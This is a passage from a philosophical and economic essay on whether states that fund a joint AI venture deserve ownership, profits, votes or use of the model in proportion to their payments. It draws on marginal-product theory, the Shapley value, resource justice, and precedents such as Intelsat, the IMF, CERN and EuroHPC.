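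Market prices also give more weight to what rich people want. The philosopher Evan Behrle notes in *Desert and Economic Interdependence* that, other things being equal, a worker's measured contribution is larger if the work benefits people with more purchasing power. A model that saves time for bankers could therefore seem to contribute more than one that diagnoses malaria.

Kershnar also says that if adding to welfare makes investors deserve profits, reducing it should make them deserve losses. So if a joint AI venture makes the world worse, the states that paid for it deserve to lose money even if it sells well. If it makes the world better, we still need to know how much of the improvement each state is responsible for.

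### Who produced how much?

In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), the economist John Bates Clark claimed that a natural law governs how markets divide society's income. He thought that, without friction, this law would give "to every agent of production the amount of wealth which that agent creates".

Clark measured a contribution by its marginal product, the amount by which output would fall if that contribution were withdrawn and the rest stayed. Suppose a farm with ten equally good workers harvests 100 tons of wheat, and with nine it would harvest 94. Any one worker's marginal product is 6 tons. The farmer would lose money by paying more than that for the tenth worker, and if farmers compete for workers, none of them can pay much less. Wages therefore settle at 6 tons each, or 60 tons in all. Clark thought the same process gives capital what it creates.

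Fiorito and Vatiero point out that Clark never explicitly said this made the result just, although he often wrote as if it did. Even economists who admired his theory rejected the moral conclusion. Carver observed that a socialist could agree that capital creates a definite part of the product and still deny that its private owner should receive it. George Wicker wrote in 1910 that proving capitalists get what their capital produces doesn't prove they have earned it. So even if we knew that chips accounted for half of a model's value, we would still need a reason to credit the state that bought them.

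Sen doubts that we could know how much of a result the money produced. Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014) quotes his 1982 essay *Just Deserts*, in which he argues that almost all production combines different resources. Marginal products are useful for deciding where to put additional resources, he says, but they don't show how much each resource produced. For example, a cake needs both eggs and flour, which is a good reason to buy both but doesn't tell us how much of the cake the eggs made.

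Behrle defends marginal products against this objection. He agrees that a worker whose marginal product is one chair need not have built any particular chair, but argues that the number could still measure how important the worker was as a cause. He borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Northcott, in which one fertilizer alone adds 2 inches to a plant's height, another alone adds 4, and the two together add 14. Taking away the weaker fertilizer would reduce the growth by 10 inches, and taking away the stronger one would reduce it by 12. By this measure, both fertilizers matter a lot and the stronger one matters slightly more. But these reductions can't be the amounts of growth that each fertilizer produced, because they add up to 22 inches and the fertilizers added only 14.

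Behrle has a different objection to rewarding people by marginal product. He imagines a hundred workers who build a magical house that multiplies whatever they put in it by a hundred. Each brings a little mud or thatch, and the house would have been finished even if any one of them had stayed away. Then 99 workers put in one bushel of wheat each, and the last puts in ten. The last worker's marginal product is 1,000 bushels and everyone else's is 100. But all of them helped equally to build the house, and nobody's marginal product includes that help. Behrle concludes that the last worker deserves less than ten times as much as each of the others.

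Small states could be in the same position as the builders. Suppose thirty of them adopt the venture's technical standards, giving the venture one large market. The market would survive if any single state left, so each state's marginal product is close to zero, even though together the states may account for much of the venture's profit.

### When marginal products add up

Sen also says that accounting by marginal product is consistent only under special assumptions. The most important is constant returns to scale, which means that multiplying every input by some number multiplies output by the same number. Write F for output, K for the amount of capital and L for the amount of labor. If MP_K and MP_L are what one small extra unit of each would add, then under constant returns

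K × MP_K + L × MP_L = F

If both inputs increase by 1%, constant returns mean that output rises by 1% of F. The extra capital adds 1% of K × MP_K, and the extra labor adds 1% of L × MP_L, so F must equal K × MP_K + L × MP_L.

The slider experiment used a formula of this kind. In one version, output in dollars was 2.5 × √(K × L). If the investor and the worker each put in two units, the project made $5. The marginal product of each unit was $1.25, which adds up to $5 across the four units.

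A joint AI venture may not have constant returns, because so much of its cost is fixed. Suppose the first 50 billion dollars produce nothing useful on their own, and every billion after that adds 2 billion dollars of value. A venture that spends 100 billion then creates 100 billion of value, and doubling its spending would triple that value to 300 billion. At the original level of spending, removing any one billion would reduce the value by 2 billion, so the marginal product of each billion is 2 billion. Paying states the marginal product of every billion they supplied would therefore take 200 billion, twice the value the venture created.

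Even with constant returns, the formula wouldn't fit this case, because it applies to small units of input and states make very large contributions. If either the investor or the worker withdrew everything from the slider project, output would fall from $5 to zero. Each would therefore have a marginal product of $5, and together they would be owed $10. Clark was thinking of markets with many small suppliers, but Forethought's venture has nine founders, and losing one could stop the whole project.

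### A venture with chips and researchers

Suppose a venture has two members, A and B. A supplies chips, which are worth nothing to the venture without researchers. B supplies researchers, who could produce $10 billion of value on their own using ordinary computers. Together, A and B produce a model worth $100 billion.

A's marginal product is 100 − 10 = 90, and B's is 100 − 0 = 100. These add up to 190, but the venture produces only 100, so it can't pay both of them in full.

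The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method in 1953 that always divides exactly what there is. The Shapley value is the average of what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. Here there are only two orders. If A joins first, it adds 0 and B then adds 100. If B joins first, it adds 10 and A then adds 90. The averages are

A: (0 + 90) / 2 = 45

B: (100 + 10) / 2 = 55

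Suppose A spent 80 on its chips and B spent 20 on its researchers. The contribution rule gives A 80% of the model and B 20%.

| Method | A (chips) | B (researchers) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal product | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Shapley value | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Contribution rule | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The contribution rule gives A four times as much as B, while the Shapley value gives B slightly more than A. They disagree because the contribution rule bases desert on what each state spent, and the Shapley value bases it on what each state added. If A had bought the same chips for 30, its share under the contribution rule would fall to 60%. If it had overpaid and spent 160, its share would rise to 89%. A's Shapley value would stay at 45 in both cases because the chips would do the same work.

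The third premise is about helping to produce a result, so it favors what a state added. If spending money itself made a state deserve a share, as a defender of the contribution rule could say, then a state would deserve as much for chips that sat unused in a warehouse as for chips the venture used. Jeppe von Platz, in *The Principle of Merit and the capital-labour split* (2021), finds a similar dilemma for people who use merit to defend capitalism. They can define contribution as something markets might reward, which isn't a plausible standard of merit, or they can define it plausibly, in which case markets tend not to reward it.

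The Shapley value doesn't fully answer Sen either. It gives equal weight to every order of joining, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't show who made what. It also depends on facts unrelated to the members' efforts. If B could rent chips elsewhere and produce 70 without A, A's Shapley value would drop to 15 and B's would rise to 85, even though A would be providing the same chips. Kershnar's baseball player likewise becomes less valuable when his team finds a better backup.

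A state's share of the payments can differ from its share of the value added, even when every state pays in cash. In the earlier example, A pays 60 billion dollars, B pays 30 billion and C pays 10 billion. Assume the model is worthless until the training run is fully paid for. If the run costs 100 billion, all three states must join. Whichever joins last completes the payment, and each is last in a third of the possible orders, so their Shapley values are equal. If the run costs 65 billion, A can pay for it with help from either of the others. A's Shapley value is then two thirds of the model's value, and B and C get one sixth each, even though B paid three times as much as C. If the run costs 55 billion, A could have paid for it alone, so its Shapley value is the model's full value. The contribution rule gives A 60%, B 30% and C 10% in all three cases.

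A defender could restore proportional shares by treating every dollar as a separate contributor. All the dollars are alike, so they have the same Shapley value, and a state that pays six times as much gets six times the share. Counting dollars also avoids an odd result of counting states, which is that A would get half of the model instead of a third if it joined the 100-billion-dollar run as two members paying 30 billion each. But a dollar can't deserve anything, so the defender still has to explain why a state's desert should depend on the number of dollars it paid rather than the difference it made.

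## Can a state deserve, and was the money rightly its own?

The argument from desert starts from the premise that a state chose to fund the venture. This assumes that a state can choose and deserve. It also leaves out where the money came from. A government may have raised it by taxing, selling oil or gas, trading or borrowing, and some rulers simply take it from their own people.

### States as deservers

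People often talk as if countries could earn credit. Cooper, in *Collective Responsibility*, points out that we hold nations, towns, clubs and even married couples responsible, in the sense that goes with praise, blame and reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a beautiful ancient city can deserve preservation. That example doesn't help a state that wants a share of an AI venture, because the city didn't choose its beauty.

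Philosophers disagree about whether only persons can deserve anything. In *The Taming of Desert*, Tam (2003) counts David Miller among those who restrict desert to persons, and Feinberg and George Sher among those who don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the strictest view, on which "the dog deserves a treat" is false, incoherent or a roundabout way of talking about humans. On that view, "Japan deserves 5%" would have to mean something like "the Japanese people deserve 5% between them".

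In *Group Responsibility*, the philosopher Christian List (2019) argues that some groups can be responsible in their own right, and he sets three conditions. The group must be able to make moral judgments about its choices and act on them, have access to the information it needs, and be free to choose. A crowd that accidentally causes a stampede fails all three. A state with a working parliament can meet them, since it can debate whether the venture is safe, read the cost estimates and vote no. A state that joins only because an ally has threatened to cut off its supply of chips is less clearly free, and so less clearly responsible for what it pays.

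A state's choice seems to be more than shorthand for the choices of its officials, because a group can decide something that most of its members reject. Suppose a cabinet of three ministers will join the venture if a majority thinks it safe and a majority thinks it affordable. One minister thinks it is both, one thinks it safe but too expensive, and one thinks it affordable but dangerous. Each condition is met, so the cabinet joins, although two of the three ministers think it shouldn't. It would be odd to say that the decision was the ministers' and not the cabinet's.

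Even if a state can be responsible, it may not be able to deserve ownership. List gives a qualified no when asking whether responsible groups should also have rights of their own. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), Vinit Haksar argues that the International Monetary Fund can't deserve to suffer as a collective, because there is no collective experience of suffering. Owning something doesn't require any experience, so this objection doesn't rule out a state's deserving a share. Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, think we can owe organizations gratitude and the keeping of our promises, but not everything we owe to people. These duties easily cover a share promised by treaty, but less clearly one that a state deserves before any promise.

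Little has been written about whether a state can deserve anything. A doctoral thesis from Boğaziçi University, *Collective desert in distributive justice* (2023), argues that writers on economic desert have wrongly focused almost entirely on individuals, and that collective agents can deserve too. It seems reasonable that a state can deserve some credit for a decision it made freely. But a state can't enjoy its profits, so we also need to know whether the people who eventually benefit have done anything to deserve it.

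### Taxpayers now and citizens later

Suppose B taxes its citizens 30 billion dollars in 2027, and the venture pays its largest profits in 2050. If 2% of the taxpayers die or emigrate each year, about 37% of them will be gone by then. People who were born or immigrated after 2027 will collect the benefits without having paid anything toward the investment.

If B's people are the real deservers, the change in who they are over time is a serious problem, because a desert base has to be a fact about the deserver. Someone born in 2035 did not give up any money in 2027, so B's payment that year can't make that person deserving. The taxpayers who did give up money could leave their claim to the next generation, but a bequest would only make the heirs entitled to a share, as it did for the vicious grandchild.

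Living taxpayers also pose a problem, because some of them voted against joining and all of them would have faced penalties for not paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a dispute about whether members share the blame when their group does harm. The right answer should presumably apply to credit as well. Someone who thinks a pacifist isn't to blame for her country's war can't easily say she deserves part of its AI venture if she opposed that too.

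A defender can avoid these problems by saying that B itself deserves the share. B existed in 2027 and still exists in 2050, just as a company can collect on an investment after its original employees have retired. How B divides the money among its citizens is then a matter for its own laws. This is probably the defender's best option, but it requires states to last. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, its two successors could divide its property by agreement. If Czechoslovakia had deserved a tenth of something, it is hard to see how anyone could work out how much each successor deserved.

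Treating the state as the deserver also weakens the appeal of the argument from desert. Rewarding payers is attractive largely because of the thought that somebody went without something. If the state is the deserver, the people who went without may get nothing, and the argument gives no grounds for objecting.

### The responsibility principle

The premise about choice rests on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the responsibility principle, that deservers must be responsible for their desert base, the fact that makes them deserving. The principle explains why an innocent man doesn't deserve punishment merely because punishing him would have good effects, since he isn't responsible for the fact that it would.

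The principle has convincing counterexamples. Fred Feldman imagines diners who fall ill because a restaurant served them spoiled food. They deserve compensation, although they aren't responsible for being ill. Someone who suffers an outrageous insult deserves an apology, and a sick child deserves his parents' care.

In all these cases, something bad has happened to the deserver. None of them involves a reward for an achievement, so it could still be true that people deserve rewards only for contributions they are responsible for. But the counterexamples do matter for states that pay nothing. If the venture's model wrecked such a state's main industry, the state might deserve compensation, just as the diners do. That compensation would be for a loss, though, and the members could pay it in cash instead of shares.

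A lot depends on whether a state would deserve its share for paying the money or for having it to pay. If it is for paying, a freely made payment easily satisfies the principle. If the state must also be responsible for having the money, the source of the money matters.

Taxes are probably the easiest case for the defender. The state maintains the courts, schools and roads that make much of its citizens' work possible, so it can claim some responsibility for the revenue. Armstrong (2021) describes a prominent theory that a country's wealth depends mainly on the quality of its institutions, but disputes what some political theorists conclude from it about justice. If the theory is right, a rich state's tax revenue depends less on luck than it might seem. But most of the people now running good institutions inherited them, so they can't take credit for how reliable the courts were before they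 took office.

Oil revenue is harder to defend. In *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Global Justice*, Armstrong asks whether Norwegians have a good claim to the fund their government built from North Sea petroleum. He considers the argument that a country earns its resources by improving them. If some crude oil is worth $10 in the ground and $15 after someone has extracted, transported or refined it, he thinks that person has a claim to the extra $5. Nobody has earned the original $10, or the further $10 of scarcity rent that arises if sellers hold back supply and push the price up to $25.

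On these figures, improvement accounts for only a fifth of the price. If C's 10 billion dollars came entirely from such oil, only 2 billion would be earned. If only earned money counted, and all of A's and B's money was earned, C's share would fall from 10% to 2.2%. Armstrong thinks Norway's case is weaker still, because its fund collects money from selling exploration rights, which doesn't improve any oil, and from taxing profits that are mostly scarcity rents.

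He also considers whether a people can have a claim to a resource because it is central to their way of life, as the Ganges is for Hindus who scatter the ashes of their dead there. That might be a reason not to drill in a sacred place, but it is hard to see how it could support a claim to money, since any dollar can be replaced by another.

Still, Armstrong warns against treating all resource wealth as pure luck. If two communities start with equal amounts of coal and one wastes its share, the other's larger stock is partly its own doing. An oil state that saves its revenue for thirty years and then funds an AI venture is responsible for having saved it. This gives it a better claim than an oil state that spent everything on palaces, but not a better claim than a state that never had any oil.

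Accumulated trade surpluses look more like earnings, but the state usually didn't earn them. Exporters sell goods abroad for dollars, and the central bank buys those dollars with local currency. Some governments deliberately enlarge the surplus by keeping their currency cheap. They are responsible for that policy, but households pay for it through more expensive imports. A surplus also requires other countries to run deficits, so no state can produce one alone.

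A state that borrows its contribution chooses to pay before anybody in it has given anything up. If B borrows its 30 billion at 4% and repays it in equal installments over twenty years, its taxpayers owe about 2.2 billion a year, or 44 billion in all. Borrowing matches payers to beneficiaries more closely, because many of the people who collect the profits will also be repaying the loan. But some of them were too young to vote when B took out the loan, and they have to repay it even if the venture fails.

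A state that borrows its contribution also may not end up bearing the cost. If B borrows its 30 billion, pays it into the venture and then defaults on the whole loan, its lenders have in effect paid for its share, but the contribution rule would still give B 30%.

### Rawls and Nozick on luck

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls writes that nobody deserves their "place in the distribution of native endowments", or their starting place in society. He adds that even the character that lets people make an effort depends largely on a fortunate upbringing. One could say much the same of countries. No country did anything to deserve its oil fields, and few did much to deserve being spared the invasions that destroyed their neighbors' factories.

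Many readers think Rawls relies on a rule that we deserve something on a certain basis only if we also deserve that basis. As Tam points out, this rule would make desert impossible. State A would deserve its share only if it deserved its money, which it would deserve only if it deserved its industries, which it would deserve only if it deserved its educated workers, and so on forever.

Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the foundations of desert needn't themselves be deserved. This seems right. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in a model deserves credit for it, even though she did nothing to deserve her intelligence. If Nozick were wrong, no state, worker or inventor would deserve anything, so A would be no worse off than anyone else.

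But Rawls may not have made the argument that Nozick's reply defeats. Crooked Timber's *Rawls against desert* calls it a misattribution, and Tam offers a more charitable reading. On this reading, people can deserve things for what they have made of themselves, but not for what came from lucky circumstances. Since nobody can separate the two in practice, desert is a poor basis for principles of justice. Nozick's reply doesn't defeat this argument, because the argument doesn't require anyone to deserve their starting point. It applies to A's 60 billion dollars, which reflects both good policy and good luck in unknown proportions. It is less convincing for oil, where Armstrong's division of the price gives at least a rough idea of how much is luck.

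Philosophers who base desert on contribution answer more directly that people can deserve rewards for contributions that luck made possible. Bill Gates didn't choose his intelligence or his wealthy parents, but he helped put computers in people's homes. Similarly, a mother who planned her pregnancy and one whose contraception failed both contribute to society by raising a child, and it would be strange to reward only one of them. Some of these philosophers discount only luck in the performance itself, such as the sudden death of a major competitor. Others also discount the advantages of being born into a rich family, but still let people keep more than they could if all luck counted against them.

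This is a good defense of a state that discovers oil by accident. Its 10 billion dollars buy the venture as many chips as 10 billion that another state saved over decades. But the defense can't be that the source of a contribution never matters. A burglar who pays for a new hospital ward with his loot doesn't deserve the hospital's gratitude, let alone part ownership, however useful the ward is.

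Nozick distinguishes the burglar from the lucky by asking whether people are entitled to their holdings, not whether they deserve them, as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains. Smith doesn't deserve to be born stronger than Jones, but his strength violates none of Jones's rights, so he is entitled to it and to whatever he gains from it without violating anyone's rights. By this standard, Norway can keep its oil money unless it wronged someone in getting it.

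That isn't enough to support the argument from desert, because being entitled to spend money doesn't make a state deserve a tenth of what the money helps to build. Some governments' money also fails Nozick's standard.

### Money that was never the ruler's to spend

Wenar (2008), in *Property Rights and the Resource Curse*, argues that much of the world's trade in oil, gas and minerals is trade in stolen goods. He starts from the principle, found in the main human rights treaties, that a country's natural resources belong to its people. Just as a thief can't give a buyer good title to a stolen watch, a ruler can't rightfully sell a people's oil unless they have authorized him to.

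The people don't have to vote on every sale, and their silence can count as consent, but Wenar thinks it does only if they can find out about the sales, can stop them without severe harm to themselves, and aren't being extremely manipulated by the seller. His clearest case is Equatorial Guinea under Teodoro Obiang. When Wenar was writing, Obiang had recently spent 55 million dollars of oil money on a sixth private jet, while most of his people lived each day on less than one dollar would buy in the United States. They couldn't learn what deals he was making and couldn't safely object.

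Wenar also argues that oil tends to bring dictatorship, civil war and slow growth. According to The New Rambler's *What Our Dollars Fuel*, researchers dispute whether this is true on average around the world, but the dispute doesn't cast doubt on cases as clear as Equatorial Guinea. It also doesn't affect the argument about theft, because Obiang would have had no right to sell the oil even if the economy had boomed.

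Another objection concerns what it means for a people to own something. According to a 2015 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the principle began as a rejection of colonial powers taking their colonies' resources, then became the idea that governments have ultimate control because they act for the people. Wenar's conditions partly answer this objection, because under them a government doesn't act for the people merely by being in power.

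The philosopher Thomas Pogge puts more of the blame on the international rules. Someone who buys goods from a gang that overpowered a warehouse's guards possesses them but doesn't own them, yet if a gang overpowers an elected government and sells the country's oil, other states' courts and police will protect the buyer as a full owner. Pogge calls this the international resource privilege. It encourages people to seize power, because those who succeed can use the proceeds to pay soldiers. When he wrote, military strongmen had ruled Nigeria for 28 of the previous 36 years.

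Rulers can borrow in their country's name, and later governments have to repay the loans or lose access to credit. Rulers can also sign treaties that bind the population long after they are gone. A dictator could therefore borrow 10 billion dollars to buy a tenth of a joint AI venture, and his democratic successors would inherit both the debt and the terms he had agreed to.

If Wenar is right, a dictator who buys a share with oil money doesn't deserve it. The premise about choice is false here, because the ruler chose to pay and the people had no say. But for the same reason, the people don't clearly deserve the share either. Their claim is more like that of the watch's owner, who can demand the watch or its value without having done anything to earn it.

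The members could respect that claim by holding the share in trust. Wenar proposes a similar trust for oil. If China bought 3 billion dollars' worth from an oppressive Sudanese regime, the United States would collect the same sum through tariffs on Chinese goods and keep it for the Sudanese people until they had basic freedoms. An AI venture could accept 10 billion dollars from a dictator, withhold the voting rights that would normally come with it, and save the profits for his country's people. Refusing the money would leave him free to spend it on weapons, while accepting it on ordinary terms would give him influence over a powerful technology.

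Pogge's argument also applies to rich countries, because he thinks they share responsibility for the rules and benefit from them through cheaper and more reliable supplies. If he is right, it would be unfair to discount only the oil exporter's contribution, since some of A's 60 billion may come from industries that ran on the same oil. Pogge argues that the global poor are owed compensation for this arrangement, not just charity. Reserved shares could be one way to pay it. The states funding the venture couldn't then object that the recipients had contributed nothing, because compensation doesn't depend on contribution.

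### Can a venture audit every treasury?

A practical defender of proportional ownership could reply that a venture has to raise money quickly and can't investigate the history of every dollar. Money from different sources also mixes, so a government that collects 30 billion from oil and 30 billion from taxes can pay for the venture out of taxes and for its secret police out of oil. A full investigation would have to go back through wars and colonial conquests, and members might use it as an excuse to keep out their rivals.

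This is a good reason not to attempt a full investigation, but the members could still take obvious cases into account. Wenar notes that commercial law doesn't expect buyers to trace everything they buy. It protects someone who buys a Rolex at a department store, but not someone who buys one from a man with several watches inside his coat. For countries, he proposes using the ratings of Freedom House, an American organization that scores political rights and civil liberties from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). A score of 7 on either scale would put buyers on notice that the people couldn't have consented. By this test, he calculated, 12.7% of American oil imports were stolen.

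The test is easy to apply, and a ruler can't escape it by moving money between accounts, because the result depends on the government and not on particular dollars. It is also deliberately lenient. Iran scored 6 on both scales in 2008 and would have passed. A venture that included rivals of the United States would probably want a non-American organization to do the rating.

A test like this could keep out the worst money, but it wouldn't show that the rest was earned. If checking the rest is too expensive, counting every remaining dollar equally is a sensible accounting rule. But the members can't then claim that the resulting percentages measure what each state deserves, because they haven't checked whether the money was earned.

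## What a contribution earns: repayment, profit, votes or use

Suppose nobody objects to the source of C's 10 billion dollars, and the money helped the venture succeed. C then seems to deserve something. But the argument from desert also needs its last premise, that C deserves ownership in particular. Ownership can bring profit, votes and use of the model, but C could also simply get its money back. These rewards differ greatly in value, and C might deserve one without deserving the others.

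### Repayment

Repayment is the easiest reward to defend. If A and B could return C's 10 billion out of the venture's income but chose to keep it, they would be treating C's payment as a gift, which C never intended. Interest would compensate C for not having the money in the meantime. If safe bonds paid 5% a year, C would need about 16.3 billion after ten years to be as well off as if it had bought them.

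Repayment fits the premise about proportionality, since a state that paid six times as much as another gets six times as much back. But repayment doesn't make a state an owner. A bank that lends a restaurant a tenth of its starting money doesn't own a tenth of the restaurant, and it has no claim on the profits once the restaurant has repaid the loan.

From 1973, the satellite organization Intelsat treated its members rather like lenders, although they formally held shares. Under its operating agreement (reproduced in Aerospace Corporation, 2021), Intelsat charged anyone who used the satellites. After covering its running costs, it used this income to repay the members' capital and pay them a return on it. The board had to keep the rate of return close to the cost of borrowing on world markets, including an allowance for risk.

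Intelsat recalculated the shares every year, and members whose shares rose had to pay those whose shares fell. The price was based mainly on the satellites' original cost, minus depreciation and debts, not their market value. Suppose an AI venture used the same method, and that it had spent $100 billion on chips and buildings, had written off $40 billion of that, and had no debts. A state whose share fell from 15% to 10% would receive 5% of $60 billion, or $3 billion. If investors valued the venture at $10 trillion, the same 5% would be worth $500 billion to an ordinary shareholder.

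### Profit without a limit

Ordinary ownership sets no limit on what a contribution can earn. A state that pays $10 billion of the first $100 billion holds 10%. If the venture becomes worth $10 trillion, the state's share is worth $1 trillion, or 100 times its payment. A loan at 5% interest would take about 94 years to grow that much.

The usual defense of such a large return is that most risky ventures fail. If this one had a 1% chance of becoming worth 10 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing, C's expected return when it paid was 1% of its 1 trillion share, or 10 billion. That equals its payment, so C could expect only to break even, even though success would return 100 times what it paid.

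This defense depends on the odds of success. With a 20% chance, C's expected return would be 200 billion, or 20 times its payment. If the chance of success is p and failure pays nothing, C breaks even on average when success pays 1/p times its payment, leaving interest aside. Several companies already train frontier models, so a well-funded venture probably has a much better than 1% chance of building a valuable one, but the chance of building one worth 10 trillion is harder to guess.

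Even if the odds really were 1%, the calculation would show only that C made a fair bet. Like Kershnar's lottery players, C wouldn't deserve much just for taking a risk.

A defender has a better argument from the third premise. C's money helped to produce something worth 10 trillion dollars, and helping to produce a larger result might deserve a larger reward. But much of the increase may have little to do with C. Suppose the venture was heading for a value of 200 billion when its researchers found a method that made the model 50 times more valuable at no extra cost. C's stake would rise from 20 billion to 1 trillion. C's money did help pay for the laboratory where the researchers found the method, but it is hard to believe that this makes C responsible for exactly a tenth of the extra 9.8 trillion.

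### Capping the profit

The members could instead let payers share the profits up to a limit. Write V for the venture's value, s for a state's share, c for its payment, and k for the largest multiple of its payment that it may receive. The state then gets

min(s × V, k × c)

which means whichever of the two amounts is smaller. With k = 10, C can receive at most 100 billion for its 10 billion. All amounts below are in billions of dollars.

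| Value of the venture | C's return without a cap | C's return with a cap | Left after paying A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 9,000 |

Under the contribution rule, s equals c / Σc, so a state reaches its limit when V equals k × Σc. That value is 1 trillion dollars for A, B and C alike, and A always gets six times as much as C. A cap therefore satisfies anyone who thinks, as Hurka does, that economic desert concerns the ratios between contributors. The treaty would have to say who gets the other 9 trillion, which could go to states that paid nothing or to people who lose their jobs because of the model.

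The cap has to be high enough to compensate for the risk. At a 1% chance of success, a cap of 10 would give C an expected return of 1 billion for its 10 billion. To break even on profit alone, C would need at least a 1/k chance of success, or 10%. Negotiators can therefore ask what chance of success a state's minimum cap implies. A state that says it can't accept any cap below 100 is in effect claiming that the venture has about a 1% chance of success, and its taxpayers may question why it should join at those odds.

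With a fixed multiple, the annual return also depends on when the money arrives. Ten times a payment is a return of about 58% a year if it arrives after five years, but only 12% if it arrives after twenty. Capping the annual return would solve this. A harder problem is that states can take their gains in other forms. Once A has reached its limit, it could use its votes to make the venture sell access cheaply to A's own companies. A cap on profit therefore needs rules about prices too.

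OpenAI once had a cap of this kind. When it set up a company to raise money in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the limits was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In C's case, a cap of 100 times its contribution would make no difference until the venture was worth more than 10 trillion dollars.

The caps ended when OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. All shareholders now hold ordinary stock that rises in proportion to the company's value. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit received 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The nonprofit will also get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Transformer reports the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's argument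 that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with over half, because it was giving up a claim to the trillions that AGI might bring.

OpenAI says the new structure gives it a way to raise capital, and states might also prefer a venture without a cap on returns. But these incentives don't show that investors who refuse a cap deserve uncapped returns.

### Votes

C has a reasonable claim to some control over how the venture spends its money. Without any, C couldn't object if A hired its own companies at three times the normal price. This supports giving payers votes on budgets, contracts and audits.

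Paying for the venture gives states a much weaker claim to votes on when to release a model than to a financial return, because a release could affect billions of people whose states paid nothing. A donor who pays for a hospital's new operating theater can fairly ask to see the accounts, but doesn't deserve to choose which patients have surgery. We usually give people power over others because we expect them to use it well or because those affected have chosen them, and a large payment is poor evidence of either. A state with 60 billion dollars at stake might be careful, but it will also want to earn its money back, which is a reason to release the model early.

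Intelsat, founded by governments in 1964, is the best-known case of a joint venture with votes in proportion to shares. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States had a large technical lead and could have built a satellite network alone, but chose a joint project largely because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. Forecasts of international telephone traffic determined the votes. Long domestic calls to places like Hawaii and Guam counted too, which raised the American share.

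Under the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), each member had a quota, paid that percentage of the costs and cast that percentage of the votes. Members also owned the satellites in proportion to what they contributed. As in Forethought's plan for AGI, though, the members fixed the shares first and then paid according to them, so Ireland couldn't raise its quota from 0.35% to 5% by offering more money.

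Forethought gives the first American share as 60.1%, although the treaty's annex lists 61%. New members could together take at most 17% of the quotas, and every founder's share shrank in proportion, so the United States could never fall below about 50.5%. It could pass ordinary decisions alone, but important ones, such as budgets and the type of satellite, needed the agreement of members with another 12.5 percentage points. For some decisions, this requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so Europe couldn't block those decisions indefinitely.

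New rules took effect in 1973. Under the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), each member's investment share followed its actual use of the satellites. No member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other members divided any excess equally. A heavy user could therefore have to provide half of the capital but cast only 40% of the votes. Two other bodies, which dealt with general policy and rules, gave every member one vote.

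In the *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969), Kuwait's delegates accept that a member with a greater financial stake must have a greater say. But they complain that if members invested in proportion to their use, fewer than ten countries would control over two thirds of the shares.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, also links votes to money. Each member has a quota that roughly reflects the size and openness of its economy. The quota determines what the member pays in, most of its votes and how much it can normally borrow. But the IMF divides about 5.5% of all votes equally among its members, and these basic votes are nearly all that a very small country like Tuvalu has. As with Intelsat, a member can't get a larger quota just by offering to pay more. Members with 85% of the votes have to approve the change,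 so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block it.

CERN separates votes from payment completely. Each member pays according to its national income and has one vote in the governing council. Germany pays about a fifth of the members' contributions and has the same vote as Bulgaria.

Here is how A, B and C would vote under each system if they still paid 60, 30 and 10 billion dollars.

| Voting rule | A | B | C |
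|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution rule | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Basic votes, as in the IMF | 58.5% | 30.2% | 11.3% |
| Cap of 40%, as in Intelsat | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| One vote each, as in CERN | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Votes pose a problem for the premise about proportionality because a state's share of the votes isn't the same as its share of influence. If a simple majority decides, A wins every time with its 60%, and B gets no influence for its 30 billion dollars. If decisions need two thirds, A needs the support of either B or C. In that case, applying the Shapley value to votes gives A two thirds of the influence and B and C one sixth each, the same division as for the 65-billion-dollar training run.

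Capping the largest member's votes doesn't always help the smallest member. Under the 40% cap, C's share of the votes doubles from 10% to 20%. But if decisions need a two-thirds majority, the 60% that A and C now hold together is not enough, so A needs B, and C's vote never matters. States that want influence in proportion to payment would have to set the required majorities as carefully as the vote shares.

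Some companies also separate votes from ownership. OpenAI's nonprofit owns about a quarter of the company, but special voting rights let it appoint the entire board.

### Use

Using the model seems a fitting reward for helping to build it. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, shows how members can divide use in proportion to payment. Under its governing regulation, the EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running a high-end supercomputer. The country that hosts the machine pays the rest, alone or with partners. The EU's share of the computing time is proportional to its share of the cost. In board decisions about a particular machine, the countries that fund it also vote in proportion to their commitments to it.

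The countries in the consortium behind LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, divide half of its computing time according to what each paid. The other half belongs to the EU and is open to researchers from many countries. If a country paid 20 million euros towards a machine that cost 200 million, it would get a tenth of the time, equal to the whole machine for about 876 hours a year.

The regulation also protects the EU from dilution. If another country joins the hosts later, its payment can't reduce the EU's ownership rights or the EU's percentage of the time. The newcomer's share has to come out of the existing hosts' part.

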